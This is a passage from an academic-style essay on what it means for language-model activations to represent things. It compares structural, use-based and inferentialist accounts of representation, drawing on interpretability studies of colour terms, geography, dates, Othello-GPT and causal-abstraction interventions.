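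A structural match explains why such reasoning works. If the activations and the events are isomorphic with respect to order, a researcher who sees activations of 0.3 and 0.6 can conclude that the event matched to 0.3 came earlier. The researcher can also conclude that exactly one of the four events lies between those of 1900 and 1980, because exactly one of the four activations lies between 0.1 and 0.6. In general, any statement built from the order relation with "not", "and", "some" and "every" is true of the activations if and only if it is true of the events.

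Weaker mappings support fewer conclusions. Under the earlier homomorphism from activations to two periods, a reader who inferred a later period from a higher activation would sometimes be wrong. Each weakening of the isomorphism requirement therefore makes the theory easier to satisfy but invalidates some of the inferences that made it appealing.

### The geometry of colour words

Experiments on language models have found matches of roughly this kind. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked whether models trained only on text arrange colour words the way people perceive colours. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which are all small and old by current standards.

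Abdou and colleagues represented colour perception with CIELAB, a coordinate system with one axis for lightness, one from red to green and one from blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in it corresponds to how different they look. From an existing dataset in which 51 speakers of American English had named each of 330 colour chips, Abdou and colleagues took the 18 most common terms and placed each one at the average position of the chips given that name. To represent a term in a model, they averaged the model's activation vectors for it over many sentences. The most controlled condition used 366 simple sentences per term, such as one saying that a skirt is red.

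They then applied representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method that Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008. RSA does not compare vectors with colours directly. It records how similar every item is to every other within each space and compares the two resulting tables. If terms i and j have vectors eᵢ and eⱼ, and their colours are a distance d(i, j) apart in CIELAB, the entries in the tables are

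Aᵢⱼ = r(eᵢ, eⱼ) and Bᵢⱼ = exp(−c · d(i, j)²)

where r is the ordinary correlation coefficient and c is a constant, here 0.001. The score is Kendall's rank correlation between the tables. Ignoring ties, this is

τ = (n₊ − n₋) / (n₊ + n₋)

Here n₊ is the number of comparisons on which the tables agree, as when red is more similar to orange than to blue in both, and n₋ is the number on which they disagree. Only the order of the entries matters, so the exponential in B has no effect on τ. When τ over the whole table equals 1, the mapping from words to colours is an isomorphism with respect to the relation "this pair is more alike than that pair", so RSA gives a graded version of the philosophers' condition.

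The scores were far below 1. In BERT's best layer, τ was 0.26 with randomly sampled sentences and 0.24 with the controlled ones. A τ of 0.26 means that the tables agree on about 63% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was statistically significant, but not after the researchers shuffled the colours. The match was still coarse. In both spaces violet was close to purple and lavender and far from olive and grey, but the order within such clusters did not consistently match.

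Much simpler methods came close. FastText, which assigns each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23, and counts of which words occur within three words of a colour term scored 0.17. So a good part of the structure is already present in which words appear near colour terms. Colour terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", tended to match the perceptual space less well.

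Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the word vectors to the CIELAB coordinates. For BERT in the controlled condition, the share of variance explained was up to 0.76 higher than in a control with shuffled colours. This result probably differs from the RSA scores because a linear map can pick out the dimensions that carry colour and ignore the rest, whereas RSA uses the whole vector. In the philosophers' terms, the linear map tests for an embedding of colours in part of the space. The choice of mapping can therefore determine whether the same network seems to mirror colour well or badly.

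### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They gave Llama 2 models the names of places, people and works, along with news headlines, and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each. They fitted linear probes to these vectors to predict coordinates or dates. The table gives their results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

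| Items | Number | Probe predicts | R² | Error, block included | Error, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, world | 39,585 | Latitude, longitude | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places, United States | 29,997 | Latitude, longitude | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places, New York City | 19,838 | Latitude, longitude | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
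| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

More flexible, nonlinear probes did little better, which suggests that the information lies along straight directions.

The last two columns address a problem that Gurnee and Tegmark raised themselves. A network might contain only a separate feature for each country, with no geometry connecting them. A probe could still produce a good map by learning each country's latitude from the training data and using those latitudes as weights in a sum of the country features. The map would then be in the probe, not the model. To test this, they withheld one block of data at a time, such as a country or a century, from the probe's training data and tested the probe on that block. Their error measure for each item is the fraction of items that the probe places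 closer to that item's true position than it places the item itself, so random guessing gives 0.5.

Errors rose for places but stayed well below 0.5, except in New York City, where the model did poorly anyway. Errors for historical figures hardly changed. When a country was missing from the training data, the probe tended to place it in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has a geometry of its own, and that the probe had memorised how to convert that geometry into latitude and longitude. They added that a hierarchy of membership features with other boundaries could produce the same result.

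The accuracy requirement and the structural view differ on the missing country. If the reading is that the activations give a place's latitude and longitude, it is false for every place in that country. If the reading is only that they preserve relative position, it is roughly true. Neither reading establishes whether the model uses the information, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has complicated the findings on dates. The neurons that Li and colleagues studied preserve something like distance from the present rather than order, and the early layers of OLMo2-7B treat some ordinary numbers as years. Asking whether a network mirrors time therefore makes little sense unless one specifies which relation among dates it is supposed to preserve, and over which inputs.

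### Interpretability as a translation

Some recent work builds structure preservation into the definition of interpretability. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a function m interpretable to a user if the user can reach the same results by reasoning in their own terms. If h is the user's way of reasoning and τ (here a translation, not a correlation) turns the model's variables into the user's, the requirement is

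τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

They call this inference equivariance. In their example, a model takes two numbers describing a picture of a digit and outputs a third. Given (0, 0), it outputs 1. A user can translate that output as "even", or translate the input as "not a one, not red" and then work out that the digit is even. The model is completely interpretable to that user if the two routes always agree, and partly interpretable if they agree on only some inputs. Agreement on every input is the condition for a homomorphism, with functions in place of relations.

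A structural match is hard to check because even an input of 100 black-and-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible cases, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues therefore look for a small set of concepts that retains everything relevant to the output. They also concede that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable τ and h, which raises Newman's objection that a structural match is trivial to obtain.

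To exclude bad translations that still match in structure, the definition also requires the translation τ to be sound, meaning that any object that satisfies a sentence must also satisfy its translation. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" passes this test, but translating it as "unum" (one) fails because "unum" is not true of every red thing. Soundness requires concepts to be true of objects, so a definition that began with structure alone now includes part of the accuracy requirement.

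Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply a similar idea to the parts of a network. They use category theory, the mathematics of mappings that preserve how things combine. A network's syntax, S, is a diagram of its components and their connections. Its semantics, C, consists of the functions that the components compute, and a mapping ⟦·⟧ takes each component to its function. An interpretation adds two mappings into a set H of terms that people understand: I_S labels the components, and I_C labels the functions. Drawn as a triangle with corners S, C and H, the diagram must commute, which means that both routes from S to H give the same label:

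I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧

A researcher who labels components by their position in the network might give different labels to two components that compute the same function. This would violate the condition, which requires each component to have the label assigned to its function.

Labelling every component "a mathematical function" would also satisfy the condition, as Gauderis and colleagues point out. They therefore require that someone could roughly rebuild each component's function from its label. If I*_C is the mapping from labels back to functions, and d measures the difference between two functions, then

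d(⟦f⟧, I*_C(I_S(f))) ≤ ε for every component f

The interpreter chooses the tolerance ε and the inputs on which to measure d. Gauderis and colleagues prefer the most concise explanation that passes. If d also covers what happens when researchers intervene on the network, the test becomes causal, as in the related framework of causal abstraction.

A looser condition comes from Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They start from the observation that a user's score for a concept means little by itself. Nobody learns much from hearing that an apple has a size of 1.3, but people agree that enlarging the apple should raise the number. So for any change to an object that raises the user's score for a concept, the model's score must rise too:

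if Δc_user > 0, then Δc_model > 0

The amount does not matter. One can treat any two objects in a dataset as "before" and "after" and check whether the model ranks them as the user does. The four activations in the earlier example satisfy this condition for the concept "later", but the version with the middle two swapped fails it on one pair. The neurons that Li and colleagues studied would fail it for "later" but might satisfy it for "further from the present".

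In the 2026 paper, this kind of alignment between features and concepts is only the first of three conditions for a model to be interpretable. The second is that the model's output depends only on the shared concepts, and the third is that the model combines them in ways the user can follow.

### Direction, error and missing targets

Isomorphism can't be enough for representation, because it is symmetric and representation is not. If a model's activations are isomorphic to the dates of four historical events, the dates are also isomorphic to the activations. But the dates don't represent the activations, just as an aeroplane's wing doesn't represent a photograph of its cracks. Homomorphisms and embeddings avoid this problem because they need not run in both directions. However, every structure still maps onto itself, so a purely structural theory implies that everything represents itself.

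A structural match can also exist without representation. Mathematicians studied Hilbert spaces before physicists used them in quantum theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if isomorphism were enough for representation, we would have to conclude that Hilbert invented quantum mechanics. Very different systems, such as a pendulum and an electric circuit, can share the same structure, so a match does not determine which system is being represented.

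The simplest theory's treatment of error causes the most trouble for interpretability. Under that theory, a misrepresentation is not a representation at all, so a researcher checking whether a feature represents a date incorrectly would be looking for something impossible.

The weaker mappings help only with some kinds of imperfection. Homomorphisms allow for merged items, and partial isomorphisms allow for relations that a model leaves out. But when the activations for 1940 and 1980 are swapped, the network has the two events in the wrong order, which is different from leaving their order out. Treating the order as undefined would restore a partial isomorphism, but it would describe an error as an omission. A graded score such as Kendall's τ allows for error but, like counting ordered pairs, leaves open what threshold to use.

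A further difficulty concerns what the model's state is mapped to. Isomorphisms hold between structures, and atoms, towns and colours are not sets with relations on them, so something has to supply the structure. Suppes located it in data models, the organised results of measurement. In the colour study, Abdou and colleagues compared BERT with a table of coordinates, and each term's coordinates depended on which chips 51 people had called by that name. A match with that table is partly a match with how people use colour words, which is less surprising in a model that has learned from text. Van Fraassen answers the general worry about matching data rather than phenomena by arguing that, for someone who is using a model, there is no practical difference between representing a phenomenon and representing the data drawn from it, but for a language model that difference seems to be what is in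 dispute.

Phlogiston does not exist, so it has no structure for anything to match. A feature that responds to eighteenth-century discussions of phlogiston could at best match the structure of those discussions.

### A user who proposes the mapping

Many structuralists have now revised their account to require a user. They hold that a model M represents a target T if and only if someone uses M to represent T by proposing that their structures match in some specified way. Van Fraassen holds that nothing is a representation unless someone uses, makes or takes it to represent something. Bueno describes representation as "an intentional act relating two objects".

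This supplies the direction that matching structure lacks, because a person who uses activations to stand for dates is not also using dates to stand for activations. Hilbert did not invent quantum mechanics, since he did not propose his spaces as a description of atoms. The account also allows for error, because a proposal can be false. A researcher who claims that the swapped activations preserve the order of events has still made a claim about them, though a mistaken one. Phlogiston remains a problem, since it is unclear what it would mean to propose a match with something that does not exist.

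On this view, the person's proposal makes M a representation of T, and the match determines whether that representation is accurate. The claim that matching structure is enough then becomes a claim about accuracy, which is more modest and much easier to defend. It also gives researchers a usable standard for their readings. "Higher activation along this direction goes with a later event" specifies the states, the domain and the relation, so anyone can test it. The label "year" alone omits the relation, so it is hard to say what would count against it.

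The reply is weaker when applied to the feature itself. Callender and Cohen think stipulation is enough to make one thing represent another, as when a diner lets the salt shaker stand for Madagascar. But the salt shaker didn't represent Madagascar before the diner stipulated that it did. Language models matched tenses to dates before any researcher proposed a mapping from their activations to years. If those activations already represented years, the proposal cannot be what made them do so.

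Philosophers of mind face the same problem with brains, and they too seldom treat a structural match as sufficient. Williams distinguishes strong structuralists, who hold that only structural correspondence can give internal states their content, from moderate ones, who allow other relations, such as correlation. Both camps usually add a condition, and he reports broad agreement that, roughly, the system itself must use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task.

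## The view that the network must use the matching structure

Williams takes an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and there may well be a way to pair the neurons in a person's brain with objects in the room so that the order of the neurons' hues matches some order among the objects. Nobody would conclude that the hues represent the objects, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. Defenders of the use view would say that the brain does not use this match.

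According to Lee and Calder, whom Williams quotes, a system exploits a match when the outcome of its task depends on a component that structurally resembles the things the task involves, and its success depends on how close the resemblance is. Shea developed a theory of this kind in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also appeal to exploitation in a 2017 paper, whose title describes structural representations as "causally relevant and different from detectors". A detector, such as a smoke alarm, only has to go off when the thing it detects is there.

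### Place cells and what exploitation requires

The standard example is rat navigation. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which is most active when the animal is in a particular location. That alone would make them detectors, but cells for adjacent places also tend to excite each other, so the connections among the cells mirror the layout of the places. In several models of route planning, the network of place cells runs "offline", independently of the rat's current location, and uses these connections to find the shortest route to a goal.

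Suppose that a wall separates places A and D, so the rat has to go around through B and C, but the cells for A and D are strongly connected. A rat that planned its route from these connections would go straight from A to D and run into the wall. With more faults of this kind, it would fail more often. On the use view, we can say that the connections represent the layout because the rat's success depends on how well they match it. Whether rats really plan this way is an empirical question that the models do not settle.

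Williams, drawing on Shea, divides exploitation into two questions. One is whether later processing is causally sensitive to the relations among the internal states. Sensitivity to each state by itself is not enough, because a structural correspondence concerns how the states are related. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) reported some relevant evidence from language models answering questions about capital cities. In certain layers, the models add a vector to the activation vector, which changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in runs about other countries, it tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". So a fixed displacement in activation space seems to partly account for how the models get from a country to its capital. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, which suggests that the full mechanism is more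 complicated.

The other question is whether the network's success depends on the match with the domain that the reading mentions. The distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances between its own states, the match with the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

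Chen and colleagues came close to testing this directly in 2023. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, two older language models. Then they shifted the activations for a city towards or away from the values that fit its true coordinates, which tightened or loosened the match with the globe. Loosening it made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and tightening it made them slightly better. Chen and colleagues suspected that the gain was small because the models had little room to improve. Williams notes that they did not compare this match with rival ones, so the models might instead depend on a match with the ways people write about places.

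Any test of this sort needs a standard of success. In keeping with teleosemantics, Shea counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour. For a neural network, the obvious place to look for such outcomes is its training.

### Harding's three criteria

A network can use information, just as it can use a structural match. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a network represents a property of its inputs, and specifies an experiment for each. Harding divides the network at some layer. The earlier part turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), and the later part turns h(s) into an output. A task consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is.

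The information criterion requires the activations to carry information about the property Z, for example whether a noun is singular or plural. Harding measures this by mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which measures our uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation vector h. H(Z | h) is hard to calculate for a large network, but a probe's expected loss is never lower than it. A low loss on new inputs therefore puts a lower bound on how much information the activations carry about Z. This requirement is much weaker than Dretske's, since the activations need only reduce the uncertainty, not remove it.

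For the use criterion, the network must rely on this information to perform the task. The test is an intervention that Harding calls "ablate". It replaces h with an edited vector h* that is less informative about Z:

H(g(h*)) > H(g(h)) for every plausible probe g

where g(h) is the probe's probability distribution over the possible values of Z. The condition covers every plausible probe because we do not know how the later layers decode the information. If the edit confused only one probe, the later layers might still read the property in some other way. The edit must also leave other properties alone, so probes for those should give nearly the same answers before and after it.

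After the edit, the output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the edit changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using information about whether the subject is singular. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but not because it lost the information about number. The test also has to use inputs where the property matters for the task, which is not true of many inputs.

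The misrepresentation criterion says that it must be possible for the activations to get the property wrong. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher edits the activation vector so that the probes move towards the correct answer, "noun", while probes for other properties stay roughly where they were. In symbols,

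D(p ‖ g(h*)) < D(p ‖ g(h))

where p is the true distribution, which gives "noun" a probability of 1, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If BERT now gives the sentence a better chance of being grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word. If the activations had carried no information about parts of speech in the first place, there would have been no representation to be wrong.

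The use view can distinguish an incorrect representation from a missing one, which the simplest structural theory could not. In the earlier example, where the activations for 1940 and 1980 are swapped, the direction still carries information about dates. If the network relies on that direction to choose a tense, and correcting the two values improves its choices, then the network misrepresented the two dates.

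Real experiments only approximate these tests. Iterative null space projection, for example, trains a linear probe for a property, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats this until linear probes can no longer detect the property. Harding objects that this procedure can also remove information about other properties, and that a nonlinear probe may still recover the original one. Researchers can also copy in the activation vector from another sentence that differs only in the relevant property, but this assumes that the network represented the other sentence correctly. Harding recommends training several probes for each property and comparing the effect of an edit with that of random edits of the same size.

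Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt the three criteria as part of an account of what interpretability researchers are trying to explain. They keep the first two mostly unchanged, but for the third they induce an error, whereas Harding corrects a suspected one. A researcher takes activations that contain information about Z, patches that information into a run on an input that lacks Z, and checks whether the model becomes more likely to treat the input as having Z. This test is easier to carry out because nobody has to find a mistake first, but it is weaker. It shows that the researcher can make the state wrong, which might be possible for almost any state with a causal role, and it does not identify a case where the network got the property wrong on its own.

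They also treat the criteria as enough for something to be a representation. Harding more cautiously describes the criteria as building blocks that different theories of representation can develop in different ways.

### Causal abstraction and a worked interchange

Causal abstraction extends this kind of test from one property to a whole proposed explanation by checking whether changes inside a network have the effects that the explanation predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out the form that researchers mostly use, building on definitions by Beckers and Halpern and by Geiger and colleagues.

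It starts with a high-level algorithm, a set of variables and rules for computing each from the ones before it. Their main example is a task called hierarchical equality. Given four items, the network has to say whether the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. If they are, the answer is "yes", and if only one pair is equal, it is "no". One algorithm for this computes

L = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0
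R = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0
answer = "yes" if L = R, otherwise "no"

A network could get every answer right without separately computing the algorithm's variables, L and R. To test whether it computes them, researchers need an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into those variables. The map is an invertible function φ that re-expresses a layer's activation vector in new coordinates, and the researchers assign some of those coordinates to each variable.

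Researchers then carry out interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input and a source input, translate both activation vectors with φ, and replace the base's coordinates for L with the source's. They translate the result back and run the rest of the network on it. Finally, they make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare its answer with the network's.

Imagine a layer with only two neurons, h₁ = L + R and h₂ = L − R, where the rest of the network answers "yes" exactly when h₂ is 0. The alignment map is

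φ(h₁, h₂) = ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₁ − h₂)/2)

which gives back L and R.

| Run | L | R | h₁ | h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A A B C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Source: D E F F | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | no |
| Base, with L from the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

In the base input, only the first pair is equal. In the source, only the second is, so both answers are "no". Translating gives (1, 0) for the base and (0, 1) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's produces (0, 0), which translates back to h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0, and the network outputs "yes". The algorithm gives the same answer, because neither pair counts as equal when L is taken from the source. Since neither original run produced a "yes", the edit can't have just carried over the source's answer.

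Copying a single neuron would have given the wrong result. The two runs have the same h₁, so copying it changes nothing, and copying h₂ gives −1 and another "no".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchanges on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The base and the source can each have any of four combinations of L and R, so there are 16 interchanges. With the map φ, their answers match on all 16, for an IIA of 100%. Treating either neuron alone as the variable L gives matching answers on only 8, or 50%.

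In a real layer, nobody can guess the map. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, learns it. Researchers decide in advance how many coordinates each variable gets, and generate many interchanges along with the answers y that the algorithm gives for them. They then adjust φ by gradient descent to minimise

−Σ log p(y | base input, interchange)

where p is the probability that the network gives to y after the interchange. The original version restricts φ to an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the activation space but not bend it. Researchers then measure the IIA on interchanges that they held back.

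Sutter and colleagues repeated this on a network with three layers of 16 units, which solved hierarchical equality almost perfectly. With orthogonal maps, the algorithm above matched the network much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. A rival algorithm, which begins by copying x₁, scored about 50% in every layer. But further experiments suggested that x₁ was present in the network's states and that the maps were too weak to isolate it, so a low score may be due to the limits of the search rather than to the network. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible map can match almost any network to any algorithm, so a high score can mislead too.

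This method appeals to proponents of the use view because it tests at the same time whether a structure matches and whether the network uses it. The alignment map has to preserve the effects of changing a state as well as the relations among states. The search for a year direction in OLMo2-7B used the same kind of method, with the tense of the next verb as the answer.

### A network that plays Othello

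The best-known experiments of this kind used Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict the next move in a game from the list of moves so far. It reliably predicted legal moves, although its input did not include the board.

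The researchers trained probes to recover the board state from the network's activations. Linear probes did poorly, but nonlinear ones were highly accurate. When the researchers edited the activations to correspond to a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. They cautiously concluded that the internal board could control the network's behaviour "in certain situations".

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player about to move. The original probes had used the wrong labels: black, white and empty. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes for the new labels on 3.5 million games, though about 100,000 were enough in practice, and tested them on another 1,000. The new labels made the board linearly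 decodable, and a simple linear edit was enough to change the predicted moves.

Linear probes for colour had struggled because the network labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. If Black moves on odd turns, a disc is black when it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. No weighted sum of "mine" and "odd turn" picks out just those two cases, so a probe has to be nonlinear to turn the network's labels into colours. The network may use these labels because the legality of a move depends on which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent, so the same computation works on every turn.

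"Black" would have been an accurate label for what the nonlinear probes read, and the pattern of colours matched the board. The way the network encodes the squares and the small size of the edit needed to change its moves favour "mine" over "black". The use view therefore gives a reason to prefer one label, even though both carry the same information once we know whose turn it is.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed the finding with a linear probe that turns 512 activations into three scores for each of the 64 squares. It also replaced the original editing procedure with one that intervenes at a single layer. The linear probe worked even on an Othello network with only one layer. Such a network has hardly any later computation that could use the board, so the probe's success there is poor evidence that the network uses it.

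Philosophers have mostly taken the edits as decisive. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that they confirm the causal role of the board representations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) imagines hearing something call out moves that are nearly always legal, and then discovering a grid of two sorts of seeds that shows the exact state of the game. The seeds might be a by-product that the caller never consults, and the way to find out is to move a few of them and listen to the next call.

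Othello is an unusually favourable case because the domain is small, everyone agrees on its structure, and the rules determine which moves should follow from an edited board. Ordinary language rarely has an exact list of outputs that should follow from a changed state.

### A reading in words, tested by swapping

More recent work has applied similar tests to much larger models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, produces a reading in the form of a list of words. A Jacobian records how a small change in each entry of one vector affects each entry of another. For each layer ℓ, they computed

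J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

over 1,000 prompts, where h_final is the model's final activation vector at the same position in the text or a later one. Multiplying an activation vector by J_ℓ, and then applying the step that normally turns the final vector into scores for words, gives a ranking of the words that the activation generally disposes the model to say. Each word in the vocabulary also has its own direction in the layer.

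In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the activation vector's coordinates along the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this in 14 categories, choosing replacements from outside the model's ten most likely answers. In 88% of trials, the swap moved the replacement into the model's five most likely answers.

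Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that one would expect some such effect, because they built the lens from the effects of activations on words. So they also tested concept vectors found independently, by recording the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept. They split each vector into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept vector. When they scaled both edits to the same size, swapping the lens parts put the replacement in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders.

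Even that 5% seems to have depended on the lens directions. Swapping the remainders might have caused later layers to recompute the concept and write it along those directions. When the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values throughout the run, swapping the remainders had no effect. This result supports a more specific claim than most interventions do, because it identifies the route by which the edit affected the report.

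The lens can miss information that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear when they asked which part of speech would come next. The model's predictions fit the grammar in both cases, so the word's absence in the first case does not mean that the model lacked the information.

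### Edits that work by an unusual route

The use view is about how a network normally succeeds. An intervention shows what the network does after someone has altered it, when it may work differently. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that this can lead to "interpretability illusions".

Suppose a layer contains two numbers, p and q. On ordinary inputs, p is 1 if the text mentions a recent year and 0 if it mentions an old one, but no later layer uses p. The model normally determines tense by other means, and q is always 0, but raising q above 0.25 would switch the model to the present tense, and lowering it below −0.25 would switch it to the past tense.

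The diagonal direction mixes p and q equally. The vector for the old year is (0, 0) and the vector for the recent year is (1, 0). Copying the value along the diagonal from the second run into the first produces (0.5, 0.5), which raises q and switches the model to the present tense, as predicted. The reverse copy produces (0.5, −0.5) and switches it to the past. The diagonal would pass an interchange test perfectly, and distributed alignment search could well find it, because it optimizes only for the right output. But on ordinary inputs, the later layers do not use the information in p, and q does not carry any information.

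Deleting the value along the diagonal would not expose the problem, since that also changes q. Harding's requirement to preserve other properties might not help either, because q never varies on ordinary inputs and a probe therefore couldn't learn to read it. Researchers could find the problem by changing p and q separately, or by noticing that ordinary inputs never produce a q of 0.5. The values in an interchange come from real runs, but the resulting vector may be unlike any the network produces on ordinary inputs.

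Harding similarly worries that when an edit pushes activations outside their usual range, the strange effects can build up over many layers. Ablation can fail in the opposite way when a back-up mechanism takes over and hides the loss of something the network was using. One suggestion is to measure how an edit changes the next layer's predictions, before the rest of the network can amplify or compensate for the change.

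Defenders of interchange interventions can reply that a mixed direction is not suspicious in itself. A network spreads information over many neurons, so almost any direction has some component that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues note that other researchers have disputed some of the criticisms. In the example, the problem is q, which has an effect only because the researcher moved it. The objection therefore counts against treating a successful edit as proof of use, but not against requiring use. The use view needs evidence about the route, and holding the lens coordinates fixed provided some for Claude. But that experiment traced the route of an artificial edit, and researchers need ablations on unedited runs to find out how much the model normally relies on it.

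### States that nothing reads

A different objection is that a state can have content even at times when it affects nothing. A road map in a closed glovebox still shows where the roads go. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report any that it detected. They added the direction for "lightning" while the model read the question. The model reported lightning at the point in its answer where it had to name the thought, but the edit did not make it say "lightning" earlier. If the experiment had stopped before that point, the added direction would have had no visible effect.

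Harding's framework allows for this because it attributes the representation to the whole pattern of activations across a task, and a single vector has content because it belongs to that pattern. On inputs where the property is irrelevant, the ablation should have no effect, so finding none is not evidence against the reading. The place cells of a resting rat would likewise keep their content because the rat uses the same connections when it plans a route. A state would lack content only if the network never used it, just as it never uses a neuron's color.

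The reply makes negative results hard to obtain, because a researcher who finds no sign that the network uses a feature may not have tried the prompts on which it does. The reply also makes a state's content depend on what counts as the task. Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task, so a state might represent a property relative to one task but not another. Williams wants training to determine the task, which would make the content independent of the researcher's interests. It is less clear how this view applies to a feature that affects the output only on prompts unlike anything in training.

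## The view that a reading is right when it supports justified inferences

In Harding's framework, part of what a state represents depends on the researcher. Some philosophers of science go much further, holding that people and their practices determine what represents what. Structuralists say we can reason from a map to the ground because the two match. Inferentialists reverse the explanation and say the map represents the ground because people can use it to reason about the ground.

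Philosophers devised these accounts for scientific models, such as an engineer's scale model of a ship. The accounts apply more easily to a researcher's reading of a network than to the feature it describes, which was already affecting the network's computation before anyone read it.

### Suárez's minimal account

Mauricio Suárez gives two necessary conditions for A to represent B. A's "representational force" must be B, which means roughly that A leads competent users to think about B, and those users must be able to draw specific conclusions about B from A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the account as deflationary both because Suárez doesn't try to make the conditions sufficient and because he denies that there is a deeper relation for philosophers to uncover. He compares this with deflationary theories of truth, which deny that truth has a hidden nature.

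The account easily explains two cases that troubled structuralists. A model can misrepresent its target because the conclusions people draw from it need not be true. A model can also have no target, because Suárez does not require representational force to point to something that exists.

Gabriele Contessa objects that the account does not explain how a model supports any conclusions. If the label "year" lets researchers predict which tense a language model will choose, knowing why it works would help them tell when it will stop working. Contessa proposes that a user interprets the model by taking each relevant object and property in it to stand for exactly one in the target. But this seems to require the target to have all of those objects and properties. If green on a map stands for forest, and loggers have felled every tree in the area, the green has nothing there to stand for. Yet surely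 the map is just out of date.

### Five entitlements

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord say more about which inferences count. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that sentences have their content because of the inferences people make with them. On their account, published in 2022, for a model M to represent a target T scientifically is just for M to have consequences that answer questions about T and that scientists are justified in drawing. Each inference has the form

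According to M, P. Therefore, C.

where C is a claim about the target. The inference is justified when a scientific community has secured five entitlements. The table applies them to the reading on which a direction in OLMo2-7B stands for the year.

| Entitlement | What it requires | For the reading "year" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | C answers a question about the target | Researchers want to know what makes the network choose a tense |
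| Characterisation | Users interpret the parts of the model appropriately, given what they know about the target | "The year" is the value along one direction, at the last token of the date, in certain layers |
| Measurement | Measurements of the target supply the model's values | Researchers record activations for prompts with known years |
| Derivation | P follows from the model | If the value stands for the year, copying it from a prompt about a future year into one about 1960 should change "was" to "will" |
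| No defeaters | Nothing refutes C or undercuts the support for it | No other account of the direction undermines the prediction |

The justifications for the inferences drawn from a reading depend on one another. Researchers must interpret the model before they can decide what to measure, but what they can measure limits how they can interpret it.
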